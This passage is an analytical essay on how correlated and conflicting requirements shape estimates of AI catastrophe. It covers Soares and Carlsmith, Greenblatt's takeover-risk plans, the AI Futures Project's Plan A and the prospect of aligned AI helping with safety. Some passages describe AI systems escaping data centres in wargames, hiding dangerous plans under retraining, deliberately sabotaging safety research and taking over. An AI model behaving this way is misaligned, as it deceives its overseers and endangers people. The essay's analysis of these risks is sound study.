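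Whether competence is enough depends on what is on the list. A competent government can guard its AI laboratories properly, but it has no control over how hard alignment turns out to be. If several requirements depend on luck, a long list still lowers the chance of success. The table also shows that a weak common factor makes little difference. If competence raises the chance of meeting each requirement only from 50% to 70%, accounting for it raises the estimated chance of meeting all five from 7.8% to 10%.

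### Why Soares stays pessimistic

If competent worlds are rare, success remains unlikely even after allowing for correlation. Suppose they make up 5% of possible worlds instead of 50%, with the same 90% and 30% chances as before. Each requirement then has an average 33% chance of being met. Multiplying five of these chances gives 0.4%, while allowing for the common factor gives 3.2%. The correct estimate is eight times the naive one, but it still leaves about a 97% chance of failure.

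This is roughly Soares's position, although he gives no such figures. He thinks humanity is "pretty deep in the competence-hole", and that a shock is more likely to push the world into some stranger state than to make people see sense. As an example, he recalls noticing pressure for change among American voters after the 2012 election and being cautiously optimistic that it would improve both main parties. He was right about the pressure, but what followed in 2016 disappointed him.

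Soares says his whole argument could fail if humanity rapidly becomes much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. He suspects many people already assume this about whichever field they know least. Technical researchers can see that their own field is in a bad state but trust the policy experts to cope, and the policy experts trust the researchers. If he is right, people's estimates for fields outside their own will be too hopeful, and allowing for correlation will make the combined estimate even more hopeful.

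His remaining hope comes from the possibility that his whole model is badly wrong, and from a tiny chance that humanity meets all the requirements anyway. If the model is wrong, he could be too pessimistic about many requirements at once, even if the world is no more competent than he thinks.

### Correlation in the world and in people's beliefs

Carlsmith makes a related distinction in his replies to *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He doubts that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with when AGI arrives or how well society responds to the danger, but our beliefs about these things can still be correlated. His best example is the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff". Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that alignment is very hard and that ordinary politics won't save us, so someone who comes to trust his general picture should become more pessimistic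 about both.

Suppose a disputed theory of AI has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, alignment and governance each have a 20% chance of success, and if it is wrong, each has an 80% chance. Each therefore has a 50% chance overall. The chance that both succeed is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8², or 34%, rather than the 25% found by multiplying the overall chances, even though neither success helps cause the other.

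Both kinds of correlation affect the total in the same way, because a probability reflects what people don't know as well as what might happen by chance. But their practical consequences differ. If competence drives both successes, making institutions more competent improves the chances of both. If only a disputed theory connects them, better government does nothing for alignment, but an experiment that refutes the theory should make people more hopeful about both. The 34% is an average of 4% if the theory is right and 64% if it is wrong, so anyone who finds out which is true should expect to change their estimate a lot.

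Carlsmith's point applies less well to the requirement itself, that somebody solves alignment in time, because meeting it depends on funding, caution and good judgement as well as on how hard the problem is. Competence can make both solving alignment and good politics more likely, so the two can be correlated in the world, not just in our beliefs.

Successful predictions can also create correlations in our beliefs. In his example of the lottery, the lightning and the shark, Carlsmith says that if you win the lottery just before New Year, you should start to take the person who predicted it very seriously. Soares argues similarly that if the future matches the first stages on somebody's list, whatever produced the list probably has some predictive value. Such evidence can support either side. If the past four years fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's, as lc believes, people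 should give more weight to Christiano's other views.

Carlsmith attributes part of his disagreement with Soares to being somewhat more hopeful about many things, including how easy alignment is, how fast AI will improve and how competent civilisation is. Together, these differences make his estimate of the danger much lower. But if many of them come from doubting the same theory, he could be wrong about them all at once.

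Beliefs about one AI project can also be connected with beliefs about the next. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* says that listing the things that must all go right doesn't seem to justify concluding that success is unlikely. It argues that at least four things must happen for any one AGI project to cause doom directly, so that project is fairly unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But humanity will probably build a series of increasingly powerful AGIs, and any of them could cause a catastrophe.

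If each of the four things has a 70% chance, a single project has a 24% chance of causing doom, and there is a 75% chance that at least one of five independent projects causes it. But one of the four is that the AGI is agentic, meaning that it pursues goals, and this might be true of every project's AGI or of none. If the same unknown facts determine all four things for every project, the chance of doom from five projects is still 24%.

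### What could connect the requirements

In the same exchange, Carlsmith names several possible common factors: how fast and concentrated AI progress is, when AGI arrives, how competent civilisation is, and whether Yudkowsky is right in general.

The speed of progress could affect many requirements at once. Soares thinks an AI could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone only within a narrow range of abilities. If AI improves quickly enough, it might pass through this range in a weekend. Researchers would then have no serious failure to study, and governments would have no warning shot to respond to. Carlsmith found this fairly persuasive and said he had been considering changing one of his six probabilities, because the worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may often be the same ones in which it disempowers everyone.

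Fast progress may also make one requirement easier to meet. If it puts a careful project years ahead of everyone else, fewer reckless actors will be able to build dangerous AI in time to matter. If AGI arrives late, researchers and governments have longer to prepare, but more companies and states may have caught up by then. So the speed of progress and the arrival date can each make some requirements easier to meet and others harder.

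Competence is the more obvious candidate for a factor that helps nearly everywhere. Political will is closely related, and Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk, which range from 7% to 75%, suggest how much it could matter. Carlsmith points out that incompetence can occasionally help too, if it takes the form of too much caution. He expects long delays between when a powerful AI system is developed and when it is widely used, mainly because of bureaucracy, regulation and fear of new technology rather than because everyone will be responsible.

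Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a more concrete link, which is that essential institutions that depend on the same AI models or infrastructure may fail together. The institutions meant to prevent a catastrophe may also be the ones people need to recover from it. A forecaster who estimates prevention and recovery separately should therefore estimate the chance of recovery given that prevention has just failed.

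### Backups that fail together

Correlation between successes raises the chance that everything on a list succeeds, but lowers the chance that at least one thing does. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If any one of them is enough to prevent disaster and their failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If they all fail in the same conditions, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single technique.

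One paper compares seven alignment techniques to see which conditions might defeat several at once. One such condition is that developers are unwilling to accept the drawbacks of a safer system, such as worse performance. Another is that AI becomes extremely capable or improves in a sudden jump. The paper tentatively concludes that the techniques share many weaknesses but also differ in useful ways. The analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often the techniques would fail together.

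Their point complicates the optimists' reply, because a requirement may have several safeguards, any one of which is enough. Suppose there are five requirements, each with three safeguards of its own, and each safeguard has a 60% chance of working. If all the safeguards are independent, each requirement has a 94% chance of holding, and the chance that all five hold is 72%. If all fifteen safeguards work or fail together, that chance falls to 60%. Correlation between requirements raises the chance that all five hold, but correlation between the safeguards behind each requirement lowers it, and the second effect is larger in this example.

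Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a similar criticism of the four escapes that Cappelen and colleagues describe. Grossi argues that if we have no reason to prefer one answer to another, the relationship between the layers of protection makes destruction more likely than it first seems. Cappelen and colleagues' figure of 6.25% assumes that each escape has a 50% chance of failing when the earlier ones have failed. But someone might give each escape a 50% chance considered on its own. If each escape's real chance of working is 80% in half of possible worlds and 20% in the rest, all four fail about 21% of the time.

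### Requirements that conflict

Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. Boaz Barak's July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* gives the example of restrictions on the best AI, which guard against misuse but can concentrate power. Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard, argues that the press, ordinary citizens and oversight bodies need strong AI too if they are to keep a government in check. He thinks neither complete control nor complete openness is likely to work well.

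Suppose that tight restrictions on access give a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophic misuse but only a 30% chance of avoiding a dictatorship, and that wide access reverses these figures. If governments are equally likely to choose either policy, each danger has a 60% chance of being avoided, and multiplying gives 36%. But if the two dangers are independent once governments have chosen a policy, the chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, under either policy. Under the same assumption, a compromise that gave a 60% chance of avoiding each danger would raise the chance of avoiding both to 36%.

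The conflict is more severe in some areas than in others. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, since it can find flaws in software and keep systems up to date for organisations that can't afford security staff. Sharing AI widely might therefore reduce both dangers. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees restrictions on models mainly as a way to gain time for better defences.

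A pause in AI development involves similar trade-offs. It might give safety research time to catch up, but intrusive compliance checks could concentrate power, and the leading companies might keep their advantage. If companies had to stop training new models but could keep selling existing ones, they might compete even harder for customers during the pause.

Alignment can also conflict with preventing misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that people can't carry out a long plan to seize power with an AGI that doesn't reliably do what they want. Better alignment removes this obstacle. Training current models to be helpful and honest also makes them more useful to someone seeking dangerous information. Developers also train them to refuse such requests, but people can often get around this training.

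Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a trade-off rather than a strict dilemma. An AI that took everyone's interests into account would be much harder to turn against people than one that served only its owner. An AI might also be aligned well enough not to take over, but not well enough to carry out a dictator's plans. However, they warn that partial alignment could instead make misuse possible without doing much to prevent a takeover.

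Suppose that alignment has a 60% chance of success, and that the chance of avoiding misuse is 50% if alignment succeeds and 75% if it fails. Avoiding misuse then has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of achieving both is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, compared with 36% if the two were independent. Two requirements with a 60% chance each can't have a joint chance below 20%.

Some measures involve no trade-off. Barak thinks better technical safety would help against nearly all the dangers he considers, since governments need trustworthy AI to oversee its use and reliable systems make society more stable. He thinks things will more likely than not go well, but if they go badly, he expects a "hot mess" in which no single failure is to blame. For example, a terrorist attack using AI might lead the US government to restrict the best models to laboratories and national security. China might respond with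 its own secret programme, until one side thinks it has a temporary lead and attacks. In this example, a measure against misuse makes war more likely, so the conflict between two requirements contributes to a chain of failures.

When two requirements are each very likely to hold, conflict between them can't lower their joint chance much. At 90% each, the chance that both hold is at least 80%, compared with 81% if they are independent. The more serious problem is that conflict may prevent even a competent world from reaching 90% on both. In the earlier example with five requirements, if meeting the other four limits a competent world to 60% on the fifth, the overall chance of success falls from 30% to 20%. Forecasters should therefore account for conflicts when they estimate each requirement, because a small adjustment to the final product would miss most of this reduction.

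## Civilizational competence as the common factor

Soares thinks the world handles serious dangers badly, and that this single failing makes most of his requirements unlikely to be met. The common factor in his argument is *civilizational adequacy*, or civilizational competence, meaning how well governments, companies and researchers respond to a serious danger. A critic can deny that such a common factor exists, or that the world's competence is low.

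### Why institutions fail when people know better

The idea comes from Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when individuals can expect to do better than the institutions around them. Yudkowsky calls part of a society adequate at, say, saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people there have already taken every obvious opportunity to save that many lives at that price. Adequacy is always relative to a goal and a cost.

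His central example is the feeding of babies who cannot digest food. Hospitals feed them through a vein, and for decades the fat in the American formula came from soybean oil, which contains a different mix of fats from breast milk. In one clinical trial, 37% of babies given soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 9% of those given fish oil. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital could provide a correct formula, and the law forbade its sale across state lines. Nobody wanted babies to die. Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups:

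1. The people who make the decision gain little from making it well. A researcher who runs a large study to confirm someone else's finding gets little credit, because journals reward discoveries.
2. The people who know about the problem cannot prove it to those who could fix it. Officials and voters hear many urgent warnings and can't tell which are sound.
3. Everyone would be better off if all changed their behaviour together, but nobody gains by going first. Buyers stay with a poor website for classified advertisements because the sellers are there, and the sellers stay because of the buyers.

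All three could apply to AI. The owners of an AI company keep much of the profit from moving fast, while the rest of the world bears most of the risk. Politicians hear confident experts on both sides. A developer who slows down alone falls behind its rivals. So the world could fail to stop a dangerous project even if most people in every company and ministry understood the danger.

The book also describes an inadequate system that improved. Infections from tubes in patients' large veins used to kill 60,000 Americans a year, although a five-item checklist with items such as hand washing could at least halve them. Hospitals ignored this for years, but once some of them adopted such precautions, infections fell by 43% nationwide. Slow improvement is valuable when a danger kills some people every year, but much less so when it might kill everyone the first time. A pessimist can therefore accept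 that institutions learn and still doubt that they will learn soon enough.

### What people do after a warning shot

The main hope for a sudden rise in competence is a *warning shot*, an AI failure serious enough to alarm the world but not to end it. Soares expects people to waste any warning they get. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he describes Covid as a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics. He bets that the world still won't end gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, or build and maintain the capacity to produce vaccines quickly.

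Only a handful of academics defend gain-of-function research, he says, and its benefits are very dubious. If the world can't stop that, he sees no reason to expect it will restrain AI, which has large, visible benefits and enormous business interests behind it. After an accident, people will find it easy to say that the system erred because it was too stupid. So8res adds that the American government responded to Covid by banning private tests, confiscating protective equipment that states had bought, and warning citizens not to use such equipment.

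Carlsmith found the virus research example fairly compelling, but pointed to the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, nuclear accidents that did far less harm than Covid. He also imagined an AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before people stop it by turning off the internet. He could readily see this leading to research bans, intense international cooperation and threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough to change people's minds. But he didn't expect one, because he thought few systems would be able to do that much damage without being able to kill everyone.

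The two men therefore disagree about two probabilities, and both must be fairly high for a warning shot to be likely to prevent disaster. If a serious warning has a 50% chance of coming in time, and a sensible response then has a 40% chance of following, the chance of getting both is 20%.

Whether Chernobyl or Covid is the better precedent for AI depends on the kind of accident. Everyone agreed that a reactor had caused the disaster at Chernobyl, while people still dispute whether Covid came from a laboratory. An AI that openly attacked people would be more like Chernobyl. However, countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, whereas a government that fears its rival's AI has no such substitute.

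Carlsmith's examples of helpful overcaution also include suspicion of cloning and the strong backlash to accidents with self-driving cars. These examples complicate the idea of a single scale of competence. A country that overreacts to small accidents may make poor energy decisions and still be better prepared for AI than one that weighs costs and benefits well but trusts its engineers too much.

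Soares and Carlsmith also picture the last stage before superintelligence differently. Soares expects it to resemble *Catch-22*, a war novel in which everyone fumbles. In one of his examples, an AI system draws up plans to kill all humans, and its developers retrain it until such plans no longer appear, although experts warn that the retraining hides the behaviour without removing it. Carlsmith thinks that if the heads of AI companies saw such a plan, they would react much more strongly. He is less sure how they would react to subtler signs.

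### Strange responses

Covid offers some support for Soares's view that a shock leaves the world in "some even stranger state". In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz recalls that governments closed everything they considered non-essential and handed out trillions in cash, which would have seemed impossible shortly before. He finds this hopeful because it shows that proposals nobody takes seriously can quickly become policy, while Soares takes the same period as evidence of incompetence. They can both be right, because a frightened government may take drastic measures but fail to take useful ones.

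Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has run about 100 exercises in which people play presidents, company heads and AI systems during the approach to superintelligence. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that leaders often let the situation get out of hand. After an incident such as an AI escaping from its data centre, they suddenly reverse course and cooperate to shut everything down, usually too late.

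About four games ended in much the same odd position. An international agreement had closed most of the world's data centres, and a consortium was working out how to restart AI development safely. The United States, China or both were secretly running a smaller project on smuggled chips. A rogue AI was moving from one collection of laptops to another while the police hunted it. The rogue AI had prompted the agreement, so the warning shot produced the cooperation that Carlsmith hopes for, but it also left the world in a situation nobody would have chosen. The exercises are weak evidence about real governments, because the organisers chose the starting point and the players know what the game is about.

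### How much political will changes the risk

Greenblatt gives the clearest numerical version of the claim that competence decides the outcome. In October 2025 he described five plans, ordered by how much political will each needs.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government | A lead of one to three years |
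| C | The leading AI company | The company's lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

He estimates a 7% risk of takeover under Plan A, the best case, and 75% under Plan E, the worst. The odds of takeover are therefore about forty times as high under Plan E. If these figures are roughly right, political will matters more than almost anything else a forecaster could ask about.

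The effect on an overall estimate is smaller, because it depends on how much the chance of each plan changes. If ten percentage points of probability move from Plan E to Plan A, the overall risk falls by 0.1 × (75 − 7), or 6.8 points. The other plans' risks lie between those two, so this is the largest reduction a ten-point shift can produce. For the overall risk to fall by 30 points, at least 44 points of probability would have to move to better plans.

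Political will can also come from a small group rather than a whole civilisation. Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, which depend on the leaders and staff of AI companies. For those plans, the decisions of a few hundred people might matter more than how well most governments cope with disasters.

### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, details the deal between the United States and China that Kokotajlo proposes, to illustrate a highly competent response. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's six authors, as saying the world is on track for a "really scary status quo".

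The plan rests on four principles. Governments gain time by forbidding the rapid self-improvement that could follow once AI does the work of AI researchers. Companies publish how they train their systems but keep customers' conversations private. Other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that nobody has a monopoly. Finally, progress must be reversible. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began, so neither can use them to race faster than before.

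Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the plan works without requiring the two countries to trust each other. Only a few companies can design or make the most advanced chips, so the two governments take joint control of the supply. They trace existing chips through sales records and data centres' heavy electricity use, and the authors expect them to find 98.5% of the chips. The chips then go into data centres that both sides can inspect. In the mid-2030s, governments pause development when AI reaches about the level of the best human experts, and researchers use those systems to work on alignment.

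Alexander gives several reasons for not going slower. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse, as the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia did. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might become dangerous after just over a decade. Better chips and methods would also eventually let people train dangerous systems on equipment too small to find.

When the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn first read Plan A, he thought that "too many low probability things have to go right". He then decided that this was because the problem is very hard, and that Plan A was still the best plan available. His first reaction is a short version of the pessimists' argument, part of which Greenblatt disputes. Mowshowitz quotes Greenblatt as saying that the plan isn't likely to happen but would still be useful if governments carried it out only partly or badly. If so, the plan doesn't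 need every part to succeed in order to help.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes the fullest case that governments would never agree to a deal. It argues that a shared danger doesn't settle which country stays ahead. China would gain access to American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China down. Inspections can show whether a country is keeping an agreement, but they can't give it a reason to keep it as power shifts. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers a similar complaint. It says that the present race is terrible for China, which is losing, and that Chinese leaders will realise this as AI improves.

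Friedman's other main objection is that a state has no general reserve of competence to draw on once it is frightened enough. China can direct companies, land and electricity, but is badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure. The United States has stronger legal institutions, but Congress, the courts, the states and private owners can all obstruct a president who wants to reorganise an industry quickly. He thinks Plan A relies on each country having the strengths of both. By Yudkowsky's own definition, too, a society can be adequate at one task and hopeless at another. If Friedman is right, the requirements are less strongly correlated than they would be if they all depended on a single level of competence, so a long list of them is more worrying.

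Some critics fear the plan would work too well. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that it would give governments tools for repression. The authors reply that governments can already see into data centres if they want to, and that publishing the research would let everyone else see too. This answers the worry about surveillance better than the worry about control, because the plan also lets regulators ban research methods and limit computing power.

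Soares has the opposite concern. He calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future that he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers and then continue when they should stop. He sees some hope if the attempt convinces leaders to shut AI development down completely. He thinks ten years of effort would not be enough without the judgement to recognise failure. Kokotajlo's own greatest worry about the plan is similar. He fears that regulators might approve a dangerous system because they wrongly believe it is safe, and he thinks this is most likely in the deal's early years.

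### What the plan's own numbers imply

The interview with Kokotajlo gives a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen. He puts the chance of catastrophe under the plan at 15%, and he thinks people will more likely than not lose control if the present race continues. Suppose, for illustration, that this means a 55% chance of catastrophe without the plan. The overall risk is then 53% if Plan A has a 5% chance of happening, and 47% if it has a 20% chance. The plan would cut the risk by 40 points if governments adopted it, but making it four times as likely cuts the overall risk by only 6 points. Competence can therefore be the most important variable and still offer little hope if a competent response is unlikely.

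The 15% itself may be too low. Friedman reports that the analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Even if every catastrophe followed such a breakdown, at most about 31% of breakdowns could end in one (15% divided by 48%). Kokotajlo expects a broken deal to leave the world no worse off than having no deal, and perhaps somewhat better off, because researchers would have learned more by then. But a drop in risk from more than 50% to 31% or less would be a large improvement, so the figures fit together easily only if many of the breakdowns are mild.

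### How governments have acted

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican supporter, comes closest to Plan A because it would let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028. Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by then.

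President Trump's position changed several times in one autumn. The Associated Press reported that in September he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. Reuters reported that in early November he told reporters he didn't mind guardrails, but two weeks later Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". These reversals make it harder to predict that the government will never act, but they don't look much like growing competence.

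Talks between the US and China on AI have led to further contact but few clear commitments. Axios reported in September that the two countries would hold regular discussions on AI and set up a channel for dealing with incidents. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without explaining what these were. The US treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Plan A, by comparison, would require each country to let the other's inspectors into nearly all its data centres.

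The United Nations has moved slowly even on a narrower problem. *The Science Diplomat* reported that governments meeting in Geneva agreed in November to start writing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop, about a year before the experts' deadline.

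Responses to particular incidents have been faster. Mowshowitz says that the White House's reaction to Anthropic's Claude Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier, and that it slowed some AI development. In October, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Its maintainers released emergency fixes, and organisations including the BBC temporarily restricted access to their sites. Several days later, SC Media UK reported that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had yet reported mass attacks.

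The PHP case went fairly well partly because none of Yudkowsky's three causes of failure was much of an obstacle. Website owners benefited from protecting their own sites, engineers could check that the flaws were real, and each owner could install the fix without waiting for anyone else. An agreement to slow AI has none of these advantages, so success at repairing software is therefore weak evidence that governments will manage one. This difference supports Friedman's view that competence depends on the task.

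### What would show that competence is rising

Statements and summits are weak evidence of competence because a government that will never restrain AI may still make statements and attend summits. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that governments will respond competently. If the bills and talks so far were 1.5 times as likely in a world where governments will respond competently as in one where they won't, which seems generous, they would raise the estimate to 27%. A regulator stopping a leading company from releasing a profitable but dangerous model would be much stronger evidence. If that were five times as likely in a competent world, it would raise the estimate from 20% to 56%.

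Restraint at home would also matter a lot. Kokotajlo now wishes his group's story had shown the United States regulating its own companies before asking China to do the same, because a government that has already made a sacrifice is easier to believe. Rules would be even stronger evidence if they survived a change of president. In one of his group's exercises, governments were willing to act but chose a policy that didn't address the problem. They limited computing power without finding out what companies were using it for, and researchers made little progress on alignment. A new administration then removed the limits and raced to superintelligence, which ended in a takeover.

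Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that people who disagree about AI should name in advance the events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an extremely severe pandemic. They could then see who was right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have often ignored warning signs they once considered obvious. A government that set such a threshold and acted on it would give unusually good evidence of its competence.

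Governments already face a cheaper test, which is whether to fund equipment for monitoring data centres. Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that it would later add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new centre. Governments could pay for this without deciding whether to slow AI, and it would give them an option they might badly want later. According to Friedman, the plan's own assessment lists several essential parts as not started or behind schedule. In Yudkowsky's terms, a world that doesn't do this work is inadequate at buying a chance of an enforceable agreement for a few billion dollars.

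## Whether aligned AI could secure the remaining conditions

People may be able to meet the later requirements with help from aligned AI, rather than with only the institutions they have now. If developers align one powerful AI system, they can put many copies of it to work on whatever remains. The product rule supports this reply, because someone who lists alignment first should then estimate the chance of preventing misuse in a world that already has aligned AI to help.

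In the boldest version of the reply, alignment is the only thing people need to prepare for now. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, March 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this argument as a dilemma: if superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and nothing else will matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve the other problems. They accept this reasoning for some problems and reject it for many others, mostly because of when each problem arises.

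### What AI could contribute

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety*, also published in March 2025, gives the most detailed account of how AI could help. He wants AI to improve developers' ability to make each new level of AI safe, to judge the risk of the next step, and to hold back when that risk is too high.

AI systems could propose ideas for alignment research, criticise them and run the experiments. They could make the rest of the world harder to attack by repairing software, watching for rogue AI and speeding up the diagnosis of new diseases. They could also design safety tests and forecast dangers. Forecasting suits AI because developers can check forecasts against what happens, then use the results to train a system and to decide how far to trust it.

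AI could also help rivals reach agreements. Negotiations often fail because each side would have to reveal secrets that would weaken its position. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could negotiate with full information, announce only the agreed terms and forget everything else. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, proposes AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak what they see. They would be useful for Kokotajlo's proposed deal between the United States and China, but would not resolve Friedman's objection that inspections give neither country a reason to keep its word.

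AI advice might also improve people's decisions. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. But an AI that can talk people out of false beliefs can probably also talk them into false ones. Persuading leaders to give up a profitable project may also be harder than persuading people to doubt a conspiracy theory.

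Like Christiano, Carlsmith thinks no single contribution has to be decisive. He imagines a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which many people and AI systems each make the world slightly safer.

Whether aligned AI could secure the remaining conditions depends on how fast it could do so compared with progress in AI itself. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI still more capable. In the other, AI that people can use safely improves their safety methods, which lets them safely use more capable AI. The second loop has to stay ahead of the first or slow it down.

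Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that small head starts could be valuable. A system that screens orders for dangerous genetic material is much more useful if it arrives a few months before AI that can design a new virus than a few months after. People can speed up useful tools by collecting training data, writing tests, reserving computing power and preparing officials to use the tools. One organisation can often do this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require many others to agree. In 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools.

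### Using AI before anyone can fully trust it

Aligned superintelligence would help most, but people need help before they have it. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI can radically improve safety but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. Developers would try to stay there for as long as possible and use the AI mainly for safety work. The pause that Plan A schedules for the mid-2030s is a similar idea. Carlsmith calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could take over and people rely on them not wanting to.

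There may be no stage at which AI is capable enough to help with alignment but not capable enough to take over, or developers might pass through that stage too quickly to benefit. Even if they have time, they may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, and power-seeking systems may deliberately do safety work badly while doing other work well. An already aligned AI would not sabotage the research, but it could still be wrong, and developers would still have difficulty judging its work. Soares expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers.

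According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders believed in early 2024 that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI help before making a serious effort to use it. But he accepts that if AI can't do alignment research, survival may require holding back AI development for a long time. He also says people are right to be sceptical of developers who race ahead and promise to slow down at the last moment.

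A commenter on Carlsmith's essay noted that his simple model covers only one developer, while humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed this in an earlier essay and left it out to keep the model simple. This is a large omission for anyone estimating the chance that every required step succeeds. AI help makes careful developers safer, but it protects the world from careless ones only if it makes safe methods cheap enough for everyone to adopt, produces effective defences against rogue systems, or helps governments enforce restraint.

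### The operator may not want the help

The operator of an aligned AI may want to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger arrives before the danger of an AI takeover, because it is easier for AI to help people who already have some power take over than to take over by itself. A group could use AI of middling ability to gain complete control of a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it.

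Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that even some tools for cooperation could help small cliques gain and keep power. Technology for making binding promises can also be used to make binding threats, so it could start a race to extort others.

One reply is that developers can decide in advance what an AI will refuse to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest training AI to refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones. Developers would have to settle difficult cases, such as how sure an AI must be that a president's order is unconstitutional before it refuses. This works only while someone other than the would-be ruler controls the training, since anyone who can retrain the AI can remove the refusal.

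The better reply is that people can agree to limit each other while none of them knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them, especially when the total is enormous. Once a country has superintelligence, it no longer has this reason to agree. The same applies to rivals within a country. People therefore have to prevent a seizure of power largely without help from superintelligence, although weaker AI could help draft and verify the rules.

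### The help may arrive too late

Some problems, including seizures of power, may arise before AI can solve them. Governments can take years to negotiate a treaty or set up an institution, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Presidents and chief executives often stay in their jobs for years, so those in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken their posts well before then. Early rules can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood for nearly 60 years.

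AI help may also fail to reach the people who need it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, British and American civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. Leaders who choose advisers for loyalty may prefer an AI that flatters them.

AI may learn to speed up its own development before it learns to do good safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September and is speeding up development of its next model. Safety researchers need code too, so faster coding helps both of Carlsmith's loops. But if safety research depends more on human judgement than capabilities research does, faster coding helps the capabilities loop more.

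The optimists can reply that people can prepare to use AI's help and can postpone some of the problems. Governments can change their rules so that officials can use the best models, and they can agree now on an event that will mark the start of the dangerous period. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the point at which AI has automated half of machine learning researchers' work. Countries could also agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for a time, so that people could first use superintelligence to think about how to share out the stars. Other problems can wait, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both will probably come late.

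### AI may speed up danger more than wisdom

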